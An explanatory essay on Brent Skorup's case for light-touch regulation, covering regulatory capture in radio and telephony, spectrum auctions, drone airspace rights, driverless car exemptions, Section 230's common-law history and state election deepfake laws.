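# Brent Skorup's Case for Light-Touch Regulation of AI, Drones and Online Speech

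## Who is Brent Skorup, and what does he mean by light-touch regulation?

Brent Skorup is an American lawyer who writes about the law of new technology, including radio spectrum, drones, driverless cars, online speech and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Across these subjects, he argues that property rights, courts and existing law usually govern a new technology better than rules written specially for it. The common name for this position is light-touch regulation, which means writing few technology-specific rules in advance and leaving harms mainly to general law. Skorup came to this position through the law of telephones and radio, which shaped much of how he argues.

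Skorup studied economics at Wheaton College and law at George Mason University. He clerked at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, telephony and commercial use of the airwaves, and at the Energy and Commerce Committee of the House of Representatives. He then directed research at the Information Economy Project, a law and economics centre at George Mason, before becoming a senior research fellow at the university's market-oriented Mercatus Center. He is now a legal fellow in the Robert A. Levy Center for Constitutional Studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, according to the institute's profile, *Brent Skorup*.

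The Pennsylvania Supreme Court has cited Skorup's research, as has a dissenting opinion at the Illinois Supreme Court. According to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, the American Law Institute's Restatement of the Law of Property, a summary of property law that judges often consult, also cites it. The Mercatus Center's page, *Brent Skorup*, lists citations by the White House and the FCC as well. He has served on the FCC's Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee and, in Texas, on the transportation department's task force on connected and autonomous vehicles and its urban air mobility committee. He now sits on the state's Advanced Air Mobility Advisory Committee. The biographies that list these citations are short and don't cover what the judges cited him for or whether they agreed with him.

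### The legal vocabulary

Common law is law that judges develop case by case, unlike statutes and agency rules. It includes much of tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever wrongfully caused their injury. A lawsuit is an ex post remedy because it follows harm, while a licensing requirement is an ex ante rule because it applies before any harm occurs.

Suppose a firm designs an electric scooter with a new kind of brake. Under a licensing rule, the firm must satisfy an agency that the brake is safe before it sells any scooters. Under tort law, it can sell them at once, but if the brake fails and a rider breaks a wrist, the rider can sue. The prospect of further judgments gives the firm and its rivals a reason to make their brakes safe. Licensing may prevent the rider's injury, but it may also keep a better brake off the market for years, and nobody will count the injuries that brake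 would have prevented.

Preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, complicates the choice because most American tort and property law is state law. A federal statute can override fifty sets of state licensing rules, which suits a light-touch reformer, but it can also block the state lawsuits the reformer relies on to deal with harm.

### Permissionless innovation

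Adam Thierer, Skorup's co-author and former Mercatus colleague, calls this general outlook "permissionless innovation". According to Reason, Thierer is now a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that experiments with new technologies and business models "should generally be permitted by default". He thinks an invention should be stopped only if there is a compelling case that it will bring serious harm to society, and that society can deal with other problems as they appear. The rival outlook, the precautionary principle, differs mainly in who carries the burden of proof, because it requires developers to prove first that their invention will do no harm.

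Thierer (2017), in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, bases the view on five claims. The first is that innovation is the most important determinant of long-run human well-being, and the second is that people learn by trial and error. He also argues that constraints on innovation should be a last resort, that policy should be guided by evidence of concrete harm rather than fear of hypothetical worst cases, and that where government must act, flexible remedies after the fact are almost always preferable to rigid controls in advance. The argument depends heavily on the first claim, so a reader who thinks safety or fairness can outweigh growth has little reason to accept the default that follows from it.

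Thierer denies that any of this amounts to anarchy. He also concedes that nobody has produced a widely shared definition of technological harm, which is a problem for both camps. This concession is significant because "wait for evidence of harm" gives little guidance to people who disagree about what counts as harm.

### Capture, and the two papers of 2013

Two long papers that Skorup wrote with Thierer in 2013 show where his distrust of specialised regulators comes from. *A History of Cronyism and Capture in the Information Technology Sector* (Thierer and Skorup, 2013) is about regulatory capture, the process by which firms come to steer the agency that is supposed to restrain them. Mercatus issued the paper that July, and the *Journal of Technology Law & Policy* published it in December.

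Early radio is their clearest case. At first a broadcaster only had to register with the secretary of commerce. In 1926 the acting attorney general declared that system untenable, and nearly 200 stations tried to start up within the next seven months. As signals interfered with one another, courts began to develop property rights in frequencies based on something like homesteading, so whoever used a frequency first could keep newcomers off it. Congress then passed the Radio Act of 1927, which created a commission to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". The broadcasters' trade association had proposed much the same test two years earlier.

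The commission then had to decide what those words meant. It favoured stations with ample capital and advanced equipment that could broadcast continuously. Large commercial stations could meet these requirements, but small and educational stations often could not, and many of the small ones folded. The commission also declined to widen the broadcast band, which made the surviving licences more valuable. The survivors now had a strong reason to defend the system and the money to do it, while each listener had lost too little to organise against it. Regulators can come to favour existing companies without taking bribes. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom Thierer and Skorup quote, described how a commission that must answer for an industry's performance gradually comes to identify the public's interest with that of the existing companies.

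They give a similar account of telephone history. By 1907 AT&T's rivals operated 51 percent of local telephone businesses. In 1913 AT&T promised the government that it would stop buying independent firms. Regulators read the promise loosely and let AT&T buy a system if it sold one of equal size. AT&T and the independents then swapped territories, and each ended up with local monopolies.

This history is good evidence that regulatory capture happens. Ralph Nader and Edward Kennedy, who were on the left, reached similar conclusions about airlines in the 1970s. Congress eventually abolished the airline regulator, which suggests that capture need not last forever. The evidence from radio is weaker. Thierer and Skorup take much of that history from the economist Thomas Hazlett, and its central claim is that judges would have sorted out interference if Congress had left them alone. Nobody can know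 whether they would have, because the Radio Act cut the courts' efforts short. Thierer and Skorup also acknowledge that the economic theory of regulation cannot explain every regulatory decision.

Thierer and Skorup write in the paper that one of the favours companies seek from government is lighter regulation than other firms face. By their reasoning, light-touch regulation has to apply to all firms, because an exemption for one industry's best-connected firms would be another form of cronyism.

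The other paper, *Uncreative Destruction* (Skorup and Thierer, 2013), is a reply to law professor Tim Wu, who coined the phrase "net neutrality". Wu had proposed a "Separations Principle" that would keep apart firms that create information, firms that carry it, and firms that make the devices or venues people use to reach it. A company that did two of these things would have to split. Skorup and Thierer answer that vertical integration (one firm working at several stages of production) often makes products cheaper and better, that the information economy was largely competitive, and that ordinary antitrust law could handle abuses. The Technology Policy Institute notes that antitrust law is usually applied after the harm has occurred, except in merger cases. Wu had anticipated this argument, saying that after-the-fact enforcement had worked well enough for oil and aluminium but did not suit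 industries that carry speech, where the damage affects basic liberties.

Thierer and Skorup largely agree with Wu on the history, and in the cronyism paper they quote him with approval on how the federal government protected big broadcasters. Wu concludes that the law should keep concentrated private power from forming, but they think a regulator strong enough to do that would be an attractive target for regulatory capture.

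### What Skorup took from the airwaves

Alongside this complaint, Skorup had a positive model in radio spectrum. For decades the FCC handed out frequencies through what critics call "beauty contests", in which applicants argued before the commission that theirs was the best use. The R Street Institute's *The Airwaves Are Going on Sale Again* describes the result as inefficient and riddled with cronyism. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase suggested that government could sell the rights instead. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and the FCC held the first in 1994. It has since run more than 100 and drawn hundreds of billions of dollars in bids, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *30 Years of Auctions* (2024).

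Auctions worked for empty frequencies, but by the 2010s hardly any remained. Federal agencies held a large share of the best spectrum and had little reason to give it up. In *Developing a Sustainable Spectrum Strategy for America's Future*, a comment to the Commerce Department, Skorup observed that agencies pay for electricity, vehicles and labour but not, in any serious way, for spectrum. In *Sweeten the Deal*, Skorup (2016) proposed letting agencies sell their spectrum through overlay licences. The buyer of an overlay licence gets the unused parts of a band immediately, along with secondary rights in the occupied parts and the exclusive right to bargain with the occupants. Skorup compares this to buying a city block with a few tenants who still have leases and can stay, but who may agree to leave for enough money.

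His main precedent is an auction that began in 1995, when the FCC sold frequencies that utilities, railroads and local governments were using for thousands of microwave links. The winners had to pay for relocation. Most occupants could decline to negotiate for the first two years. Bargaining in good faith was compulsory for the next year, after which the winner could force them out. Police and fire services had longer. The sale grossed $7.7 billion, and more than half of the links had left the band by January 1998. The widespread disruption that public safety agencies had predicted did not occur. Skorup contrasts this with a 2008 scheme that let new devices share unused television frequencies without moving existing users, which about 600 devices were using seven years later.

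The comparison is useful, but it does not isolate the effect of property rights. The payments for early relocation are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the relocation was due to bargaining and how much to the deadline. Skorup acknowledges that successful overlays have included some command and control. In his second case, twelve federal agencies had to move their systems after a 2006 auction. They had nobody to bargain with, only a deadline and a fund for their costs, yet 95 percent of the systems had moved by 2011. Skorup presumes that direct payments would have worked even better. They might have, but the case also suggests that a government order can clear a band when the government covers the cost of moving.

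The analogy between spectrum and land has limits too. Federal law gives a licensee the use of a channel but expressly not ownership of it, and radio waves spill over any boundary, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Sophisticated Economics for Complex Regulatory Reform* notes. *Transaction Costs and Overlays* says that simply declaring all existing rights flexible would not necessarily lead to efficient use, because of interference, bargaining costs and weak competition. Spectrum rights need boundaries before anyone can trade them, and the FCC has drawn those boundaries.

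Skorup would nonetheless strip the FCC of most of its powers. Skorup (2016), in *Who Needs the FCC?*, complains that nearly 100 statutory provisions let a majority of the five commissioners act on their own idea of the public interest. He would still give government a role, leaving mergers to the antitrust authorities and replacing hidden subsidies with open ones, including vouchers for poor households and direct funding for local journalism. He contrasts the FCC's mandate with the Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, whose sweeping language judges narrowed by applying something like common-law standards. But courts do not always restrain agencies. Skorup himself notes that the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's broad powers over broadcasters in 1943 and again in 1969.

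Skorup's spectrum work also shows how his emphasis differs from Thierer's. Both men prefer existing law to new rules, but Thierer writes mostly about the default attitude officials should take towards invention. To fill gaps, he turns to "soft law", such as industry codes and negotiated best practices. Skorup more often asks who owns a resource and which court or government has authority over it. He has brought the same approach to proposals to auction airspace, arguments over Section 230 (the 1996 statute that bars treating online services as the publisher or speaker of content others provide), and a paper on AI with Anastasia Boden.

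### Harms that a lawsuit cannot mend

Critics of ex post remedies say that lawsuits come too late for some harms and never come for others. A court can make the scooter firm pay for a wrist injury, but it cannot reverse a death. It can also do little for people who never learn what injured them, or whose loss is smaller than a lawyer's fee. Thierer and Skorup cannot easily dismiss this last point, because their theory of capture depends on the idea that people with small, scattered losses do not organise. For the same reason, those people often do not sue. Class actions, which pool many small claims into one case, help only in part.

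Thierer replies that permission is a default and that precaution may sometimes be necessary if a rigorous benefit-cost analysis supports it. In an interview with the writer Jared Meyer, he mentioned new drugs when explaining what serious harm might mean. He adds that a society that plans for every worst case also gives up the best cases. Skorup, drawing on Coase, answers that one must compare a policy with its real alternatives. A flawed court may still do better than the agency Congress would actually create, and the agency meant to serve radio listeners drove small stations off the air.

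This answer is strong where a regulator controls entry and hands out something valuable, as the FCC did, but weaker for a plain safety standard that any competent firm can meet. Thierer's exception for irreversible harms is also in tension with his own premises. A benefit-cost analysis made before anyone is hurt has to estimate hypothetical harm, and he asks officials to distrust that kind of evidence.

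## Why does he want property rights in the air and fewer design rules for driverless cars?

In the summer of 2015 William Merideth was grilling with family and friends in his Kentucky backyard when a small drone crossed his property line, and he shot it down. He had complained to the police about an earlier drone, and they had told him they could do nothing. This time the drone's owner, a neighbour, called the police, who charged Merideth with firing a gun in a populated area. A state judge dismissed the charges, ruling that the drone had invaded his privacy. Skorup opens *Drones, Airspace Design, and Aerial Law in States and Cities* with this case, which he sees as raising two questions that American law had not settled: where a landowner's property ends and drone airspace begins, and who decides.

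### Who owns the low air?

An old legal maxim held that land ownership extends upwards indefinitely. Courts rarely took it literally, but Skorup shows that they did protect the air close to the ground. In 1906 a New York court treated a telephone line 30 feet above private land as an intrusion and held that the owner was entitled to have it removed. Cities developed a trade in air rights in the 1920s, and condominium laws later made it routine for one person to own space above another's. Skorup draws on the economist Harold Demsetz, who argued that property rights tend to emerge when a new technology makes a resource valuable. Skyscrapers had this effect on low-altitude air, and Skorup expects drones to have it too.

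He relies mainly on *United States v. Causby* (1946). Army planes had flown so low over the Causbys' chicken farm in North Carolina that the noise killed nearly 150 chickens and ruined the business. The Supreme Court held that such flights could be a "taking" of private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation. It added that landowners own at least as much of the air above their land as they can occupy or use in connection with it. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), the Court said that compensation may be due even when aircraft stay within airspace that federal law classes as navigable.

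Since property is mostly a matter of state law, Skorup concludes that states must have a say over low flights. At least 19 states have statutes claiming sovereignty over the air above them. Congress declared "complete sovereignty" over American airspace in 1926, but he cites congressional records to show that it was asserting a claim against other nations. His argument is weaker for 1958, when Congress dropped a provision that had let states reserve airspace. Nobody seems to have discussed the change, so it's hard to draw much from it either way. Federal transportation officials take a far broader view of their power, and told congressional auditors that navigable airspace for drones begins at "the blades of grass". But in 2020 a federal judge in Texas rejected a claim that federal law preempted the state's drone no-fly zones.

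Skorup proposes cooperative federalism. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) would certify drones and their traffic-management systems and identify low airspace where drones could fly safely. States and cities would lay out the routes, lease them, and set local limits such as hours of operation. He models this on telecommunications, where a federal agency has authority over devices and interstate service while local governments mostly decide where the towers go. He prefers uniform national rules for online services, but low-flying drones are a more local matter.

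### The 200-foot presumption

A legal presumption is what a court assumes until someone proves otherwise. For conventional aircraft flying above 500 feet, courts already presume that no taking has occurred, and the landowner must prove that the flights destroyed or substantially impaired the property. Skorup proposes a line at 200 feet for drones, which courts could adopt if Congress and the FAA fail to act.

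Under his proposal, if a landowner showed that a drone had flown over the property below 200 feet without permission, the court would presume a trespass unless the operator rebutted it. Skorup does not say what evidence would rebut the presumption. By analogy with the 500-foot rule, the operator might show that the flights had not substantially interfered with the use of the land. It is also unclear whether one flight would trigger the presumption, since Skorup refers to "regular" flying in one passage and to flights in general in another.

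A landowner who won could expect damages and perhaps an order to stop the flights, or could sell the operator permission to continue. This would not allow anyone to shoot at a drone, and Skorup calls Merideth's reading of *Causby* dubious. An operator could avoid the presumption by flying higher, buying permission or flying only over public land. Landowners would have a reason to object early, because courts in several states have held that years of unchallenged flights can give an airport a permanent right to continue them.

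Skorup chose 200 feet partly because few crewed aircraft fly below it, and partly because he thinks most small drones are fairly quiet above it. He admits that the noise claim needs more evidence. He cites Google's delivery drones in Virginia, which cruised between 100 and 200 feet, and a news report that mayors of towns with such flights had heard no major complaints about noise. If that is typical, this evidence counts against his choice of 200 feet, because many flights below that height do little harm, yet his rule would presume that they were a nuisance.

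Aviation lawyers on the industry's side read *Causby* more narrowly. In their view, the Court compensated the Causbys because the flights interfered with the use of their land, not merely because planes entered the air above it. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law of injuries, an overflight is likewise a trespass only if it enters the "immediate reaches" of the air next to the land and interferes substantially with the owner's use and enjoyment of it. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled against a landowner who complained of regular flights at 150 feet or lower, because the landowner had not shown such interference. On this view, landowners have no automatic right to exclude aircraft, and giving them one would endanger safety by letting millions of people control pieces of the sky. The lawyers add that a height limit does little for privacy, since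 a drone at 201 feet can take the same pictures as one at 199.

They describe existing trespass law more accurately than Skorup does, and he partly concedes this when he writes that *Causby* brought a nuisance standard into the law of takings. His presumption would keep some room for that standard but shift the burden of proof, so a homeowner would no longer need to measure noise or prove a loss before a delivery company had to respond.

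The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states to adopt, tried and failed to settle the matter. An early draft made any flight below 200 feet without permission an automatic trespass, a stricter rule than Skorup's. After the FAA and the drone industry objected, the drafters replaced the fixed line with a list of factors for courts to weigh in deciding whether a flight had substantially interfered with the use of the land. Property lawyers attacked that version, and the commission withdrew it before a final vote in 2019. The drafting committee suspended its work in January 2020.

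### Selling routes through the sky

In *Auctioning Airspace*, Skorup (2019) had already proposed a way to divide the airspace from 200 to 5,000 feet, where companies hoped to fly air taxis. Regulators were planning a shared system in which operators would report their intended flights and traffic-management software would keep the aircraft apart. Skorup expected this to work while traffic was light. In heavy traffic, he thought, regulators would have to decide who could use the best routes, and every company would depend on compatible equipment that would be hard to replace. He also thought the first companies to arrive would occupy the most valuable routes without paying for them.

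Under Skorup's alternative, which is modelled on spectrum auctions, the FAA would mark out air corridors, such as one from a business district to an airport, and auction exclusive multi-year licences to use them. The air would remain public property. Each winner could choose its flight paths, speeds, landing sites and traffic software, while the FAA would set safety rules such as the minimum distance between aircraft. Winners could also sell or sublet their licences, which would let companies with better aircraft enter the market later. Skorup would stack several corridors at different altitudes so that no single company controlled a city's airspace.

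Skorup uses airport slots, which are reservations to take off or land, to warn of what happens when government hands out access instead of auctioning it. Airlines hoard slots and run unprofitable flights to avoid losing them. The Bush administration proposed auctioning a few slots at New York's airports, but met so much resistance that the next administration dropped the plan. Skorup concludes that government has to hold auctions before anyone has free access to defend.

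He also describes New York in 1968, when local authorities raised the minimum landing fee for small aircraft by $25. Peak-time traffic from private planes fell by more than 30 percent, and the share of aircraft delayed by at least half an hour fell from 17 percent to about 8 percent. This is good evidence that prices reduce congestion, but because the runways were still shared, it supports charging for crowded airspace more directly than it supports giving one company control of a route. An exclusive licence could also recreate the hoarding that Skorup dislikes, because a company might keep a corridor idle to shut out a rival. Being able to sell the corridor gives the company a reason to give it up, but the rival would have to pay more than the company gains from not having to compete.

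### A corridor over a public road

The 2019 article suggested that open access might suit drones below 200 feet. By 2022, Skorup wanted governments to lease low corridors above public roads. Governments often already control that air, and drones that stay in it don't fly over anyone's garden. Since 1961, federal law has let states allow other uses of the space above highways if the road stays safe and fully usable. More than 20 states expressly permit officials to lease air above public land or easements, although no state had used that power for drone highways when he wrote.

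Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to deliver medicines by drone along five miles of a city road in Oregon, where the law on leasing airspace above roads is broad. The FAA certifies the drones and clears the airspace for use. The city then marks out three stacked corridors and takes bids on each. Skorup suggests modelling the leases on spectrum licences, so each would last ten years with an expectation of renewal. The pharmacy wins the middle corridor and pays rent to the city. Above a state road the rent would generally go to the state, and above an interstate highway to the federal transportation department. If the pharmacy later gives up on drones, it can sell the rest of its lease to a grocer.

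People living beside the road would hear the drones, but the city would collect the rent. The drones would not fly above residents' land, so the 200-foot presumption would not help them, and a nuisance claim would be hard to win next to a road that already carries noisy traffic. Skorup counts this protection from lawsuits as a benefit of the plan. Residents would have to put up with the noise unless local officials chose to limit hours or volume. Drivers and pedestrians would also face some risk from falling drones, though Skorup expects certification, professional operators and insurance to keep it small. The last stretch of a delivery remains a problem too, because while a customer can invite a drone onto a lot facing the road, reaching a house behind someone else's lot may require the neighbour's permission or a higher flight.

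Troy Rule, a law professor at Arizona State University, wants landowners to be paid for drone flights over their land. In a 2022 article for *Fortune*, Rule (2022) called the drone companies' use of low airspace one of the largest "government-assisted property grabs" in American history. In *Drones, Airspace, and the Sharing Economy*, Rule (2022) argues that landowners already have the right to exclude drones from the low air above them. He proposes an app through which they could sell access, with each owner setting a price per crossing. Flying a pizza over twelve properties at five cents each would cost 60 cents in access fees, which software would pay to the owners.

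Rule's scheme takes account of how much flights harm each landowner, which Skorup's road leases largely do not. In Rule's example, frequent flights would cost a quiet spa resort $10,000 a year but a nearby warehouse complex only $100. Flying over the warehouses would add $10 a year to delivery costs. A company with free access to both would choose the shorter route over the resort, but if it had to pay the owners, the resort's higher price would send it over the warehouses. However, a few stubborn owners could block a route. Rule's remedies are compulsory licences at a price set by government, or the power to take an easement and pay for it. Under either remedy, government would have to override some owners' right to refuse, which is the right his market is based on.

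### Where the drone rules stand

Under the FAA's current rules, Part 107, most commercial operators must keep a drone in sight throughout its flight unless they obtain a waiver, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the think tank CSIS. In August 2025 the agency proposed new rules, Part 108, to make longer flights routine, but it missed President Trump's February 1, 2026 deadline for a final version. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, attributed the delay to a dispute over whether a drone or a crewed aircraft should give way at low altitude. The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory office for review on July 10, according to Harrison (2026), in *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*. Commercial UAV News' *The Structural Shift Reshaping Commercial and Public Safety Drone Operations* reports that the agency has also proposed a rule on restricting drones near fixed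 sites. Several states had already created their own no-fly zones around such sites.

Permission to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight would not by itself settle whose air it may cross. McAllister and Sauls (2025), in *Aerial Highways*, argue that the proposed federal rules would strip landowners of so much control over their airspace that the Constitution would require compensation. Under Skorup's presumption, a landowner could sue the drone company. A takings claim is instead brought against the government, and the usual remedy is payment, so the drones might keep flying. The takings argument gained some support from *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court cited *Causby* and called the right to exclude a fundamental element of property. But that case was about union organisers entering farms, so the Court did not need to decide how high a landowner's air extends.

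State laws differed widely when Skorup surveyed them in 2022. Nevada barred drone flights below 250 feet over a property once its owner had notified the operator, while Louisiana treated flying a drone over someone's property without permission as criminal trespass. A delivery company crossing state lines would have to learn each state's rules. Skorup's presumption would reduce this variety only if courts in many states adopted the same height.

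### Exemptions for driverless cars

Driverless cars use public roads, so they don't need a new right of way. Skorup was interested in a different obstacle, federal vehicle standards written with human drivers in mind. General Motors had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, to exempt its zero-emission driverless car from some of these standards, which would let the company put the car on the road without meeting them. In March 2019, the agency invited public comment on the request.

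In *Safety, Innovation, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Skorup and Jennifer Huddleston, then his colleague at Mercatus, urged NHTSA to be generous with exemptions. They argued partly from the wording of the statute. For other kinds of exemption, a company generally has to show that its vehicle would be at least as safe as one that meets the standard, but an exemption for a low-emission vehicle is allowed as long as it does not "unreasonably lower the safety level". Skorup and Huddleston said that requiring equal safety from GM would therefore be stricter than the law allowed. They relied on this provision even though they doubted that favouring low-emission vehicles was fair.

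They also argued that delaying driverless cars would lead to more deaths. Computers don't get drunk, drowsy or distracted, and a shared map can alert every car using it to a hidden crosswalk at once. They cited a model by their colleagues Adam Thierer and Caleb Watney, in which a 10 percent delay in deployment led to about 34,000 additional deaths over 30 years. Researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that waiting for much safer cars could lead to as many as half a million additional deaths in the long run.

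These figures are a strong argument against assuming that delay is automatically the safe choice. But they depend on driverless cars becoming safer than human drivers, and they cannot show that the car GM wanted to deploy was safe enough. They are also forecasts, which supporters of permissionless innovation usually distrust when they are used to justify restrictions.

Huddleston and Skorup called exemptions a stopgap until NHTSA updated its standards, and warned that without more general rules, uncertainty could slow development. Skorup's own history of radio suggests another reason to update the standards soon. Case-by-case exemptions give an agency discretion over which companies may proceed, and a company the size of GM can afford to apply for one. A revised standard would also apply to small competitors.

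Their comment does not discuss who should pay when an exempted car injures someone. A case for exemptions is incomplete without an account of liability, because light-touch regulation leaves such injuries to the courts. After a crash, a court might have to decide whether the manufacturer, the company running the fleet or whoever maintained the sensors was at fault, and the injured person might need the car's data to prove it. If courts also held that a federal exemption preempted claims about the car's design, the victim would lose the protection of both the safety standard and a lawsuit over the design.

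### Is this still light-touch?

Skorup's proposals for cars fit the light-touch label easily, since they would remove or loosen rules that apply before any harm occurs. His proposals for the air are harder to classify, because someone has to draw the corridors, hold the auctions and enforce the boundaries. A 200-foot line for drones is itself a technology-specific rule, even if judges create it. The factor test that the Uniform Law Commission considered was closer to light-touch regulation in the ordinary sense, because it let a drone fly until someone showed that it had interfered with the use of their land. Skorup's presumption would require many operators to get permission from private landowners first.

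He reasonably answers that operators already need permission and often can't tell whose. He said on a podcast, the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Tech Roundup Episode 12*, that this uncertainty was holding back long-distance services. With clear property rights, a company would at least know whom to pay. Those rights could also remove some federal restrictions. In *Federal Advanced Air Mobility and Unmanned Aerial Systems Policy*, Skorup (2023) asked Congress and the FAA to make it easier for landowners and their agents to fly drones at low altitude, say under 200 feet, for jobs such as farming and railway inspection. A farmer could then hire a drone company without waiting for a federal waiver.

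This works best where one owner controls a large area and bears most of the noise and risk, such as a farmer checking crops or a railway inspecting its own track. A delivery route across a suburb involves hundreds of owners, so Skorup relies on government to plan the corridor and choose the terms of the lease. The city in the Oregon example would be both landlord and regulator, with a financial interest in more flights. Residents have good reason to watch how it uses that position, given Skorup's work on regulatory capture.

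## Should AI-made speech and the platforms that carry it face special rules?

A person injured by a lie posted on a website can sue whoever wrote it. In the early 1990s, it was unclear whether they could also sue the company that ran the website. Courts looked to an older distinction between publishers and distributors. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was liable for what it printed as if it were the author, while a distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it was at fault, usually because it knew or should have known what it was selling. Skorup's views on online speech, including speech made with AI, start from two New York cases that applied this distinction and reached opposite results.

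### Two bulletin boards and a statute

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the developers of a computer database sued CompuServe, which hosted online forums, after a user of its gossip forum disparaged their business. The federal court treated CompuServe as a distributor, and the company won without a trial because it neither knew nor had reason to know of the statements.

Four years later, in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, an investment bank sued Prodigy over a user's posts on one of its bulletin boards. Prodigy moderated its boards, and a state judge held that this editorial control made it a publisher, liable for what its users wrote. Prodigy's general counsel later said that the company had merely used software to block posts containing any of seven swear words.

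After these decisions, a company that removed some bad posts risked liability for any it missed. It could check everything, at great cost, or stop moderating. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects a service from being treated as the publisher or speaker of its users' posts even if it moderates them. The person who wrote the post remains liable. The protection does not apply to federal criminal law or intellectual property, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking.

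In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court considered whether distributor liability had survived Section 230. A prankster posing as Kenneth Zeran had posted ads on AOL for products with tasteless slogans about the Oklahoma City bombing, and had included Zeran's phone number. Zeran received threatening calls and asked AOL to take the posts down, but more appeared over the next few days. He argued that Congress had abolished only publisher liability, so AOL was still liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts. The court held that distributor liability is a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 bars both.

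### Did Section 230 follow the common law?

Skorup and Huddleston (2020), in *The Erosion of Publisher Liability in American Law, Section 230*, argue that Section 230 accelerated a reduction in publishers' liability that judges had begun in 1933. Many critics see the law as a radical break with the common law and a gift to technology companies. In the 1933 case, *Layne v. Tribune Co.*, a newspaper had reprinted a defamatory story from a news agency. The Florida Supreme Court said no newspaper could afford to verify every such story, and it made the paper liable only if it had been careless. Courts in other states extended this rule, which became known as the wire service defence, to other sources and other media.

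Pennsylvania's highest court made a similar rule for radio after the host of a sponsored programme on NBC called a hotel "rotten" in an unscripted remark. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the US Supreme Court held that a state could not punish a bookseller for stocking an obscene book without knowing what was in it, because such a law would lead shops to carry only the books their owners had inspected. In *Auvil v. CBS* (1992), apple growers sued three local television stations for relaying a *60 Minutes* report about a chemical used on apples. The stations could have cut the programme, and they sometimes censored others. A federal court still treated them as conduits, like telephone companies.

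In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), New York's highest court gave the same protection to an online bulletin board that reserved the right to screen messages. Skorup and Huddleston therefore consider *Stratton Oakmont* an anomaly. They know of no other case between 1991 and 1996 in which an online distributor was liable for a user's post. They also cite a 2010 study in which the law professor David Ardia found that most Section 230 cases would have ended the same way under the common law. But Ardia also thought that the statute had overturned established principles and stopped judges from adapting the common law to new technology.

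These cases show that courts had largely given up strict liability (liability without fault) for people who pass on what others say. They offer less support for protecting a company that knows about a defamatory post and leaves it up. The newspaper in *Layne* could still have been liable for carelessness, and CompuServe won because it did not know about the defamatory material. Skorup and Huddleston themselves cite a 1952 California case in which a tavern owner was liable for defamatory writing on a wall after having a reasonable chance to remove it. Zeran had told AOL about the posts, so he might well have won under the rule for booksellers and tavern owners.

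To close this gap, they rely on conduit liability. A telephone company is almost never liable for a message, even one it knows to be defamatory, and they think courts would eventually have treated online services the same way. *Lunney* is good evidence for this. But they concede that the conduit rule traditionally protected only common carriers and public utilities. Unlike many online services, a telephone company also doesn't choose what to recommend to its customers. Section 230 continued a trend towards requiring fault, but it went further than most earlier cases in protecting companies that had been warned. Congress stepped in before the courts had finished, so nobody can know how they would have ruled. Skorup welcomes that intervention, although he regrets a similar one in early radio.

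His reason is partly that long lawsuits are expensive. Skorup and Huddleston cite estimates from Engine, an advocacy group for startups, that asking a court to dismiss a claim over a user's post costs $15,000 to $80,000. Defending the case through discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence, can cost more than $500,000. A small firm could therefore go bankrupt even if it won under the common law. Section 230 helps most when it ends a case early. But in *California v. Meta*, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, recently held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) criticises the decision because it will make early dismissal harder for services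 of every size.

Skorup and Huddleston accept some exceptions. Requiring platforms to remove posts when notified can work, they write, if people broadly agree that the material has little value as speech, simple software or untrained moderators can recognise it, and removing it would take down little legitimate speech. Images of child abuse meet all three conditions, and they think sexual images shared without consent might too. They cite copyright as a warning. In one sample of copyright takedown requests, 13.3 percent pointed to material that could not be found, and YouTube once removed a singer's own concert video. They expected political speech to be among the most likely targets of abusive notices.

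### Election deepfakes

By late 2024, nearly a third of the states had passed laws on deepfakes in elections. A deepfake is realistic synthetic or altered audio, image or video of a real person. In the Reason article *Deepfake Crackdowns Threaten Free Speech*, Skorup argues that several of these laws violate the First Amendment.

Skorup objects most strongly to criminal penalties. Texas made using a deepfake to influence an election a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. He compares the law to criminal defamation and reports that a state appeals court had declared it unconstitutional on its face. In Minnesota, a repeat offender could face five years in prison, and a politician found guilty could lose office. The law there covers anyone who "disseminates" a deepfake, which Skorup thinks might include someone who merely reshares a post. He also objects that neither state exempted parody.

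The main test of Minnesota's law began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, a conservative video maker, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI-generated voice imitated Kamala Harris. Kohls labelled it as parody, but Elon Musk shared it without the label, and Mary Franson, a Minnesota legislator, reshared Musk's post. Kohls and Franson then sued to block the law.

In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the law while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reports. The law covers only media realistic enough to fool a reasonable person, and the judges reasoned that a video labelled as parody does not meet that test. Kohls therefore had no standing, the legal right to bring the case. Franson had standing because the version without a label might have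 fooled someone. But she had waited sixteen months to sue over a law she had voted for, and the court held that this delay was reason enough to refuse.

The ruling resolves part of Skorup's complaint about parody, since the law does not cover labeled videos. It also supports the worry about resharing, because passing on the same joke without the label could be a crime. The court did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. It later declined to rehear the case, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), and the trial court is holding the case for possible coordination with a suit by Musk's company X.

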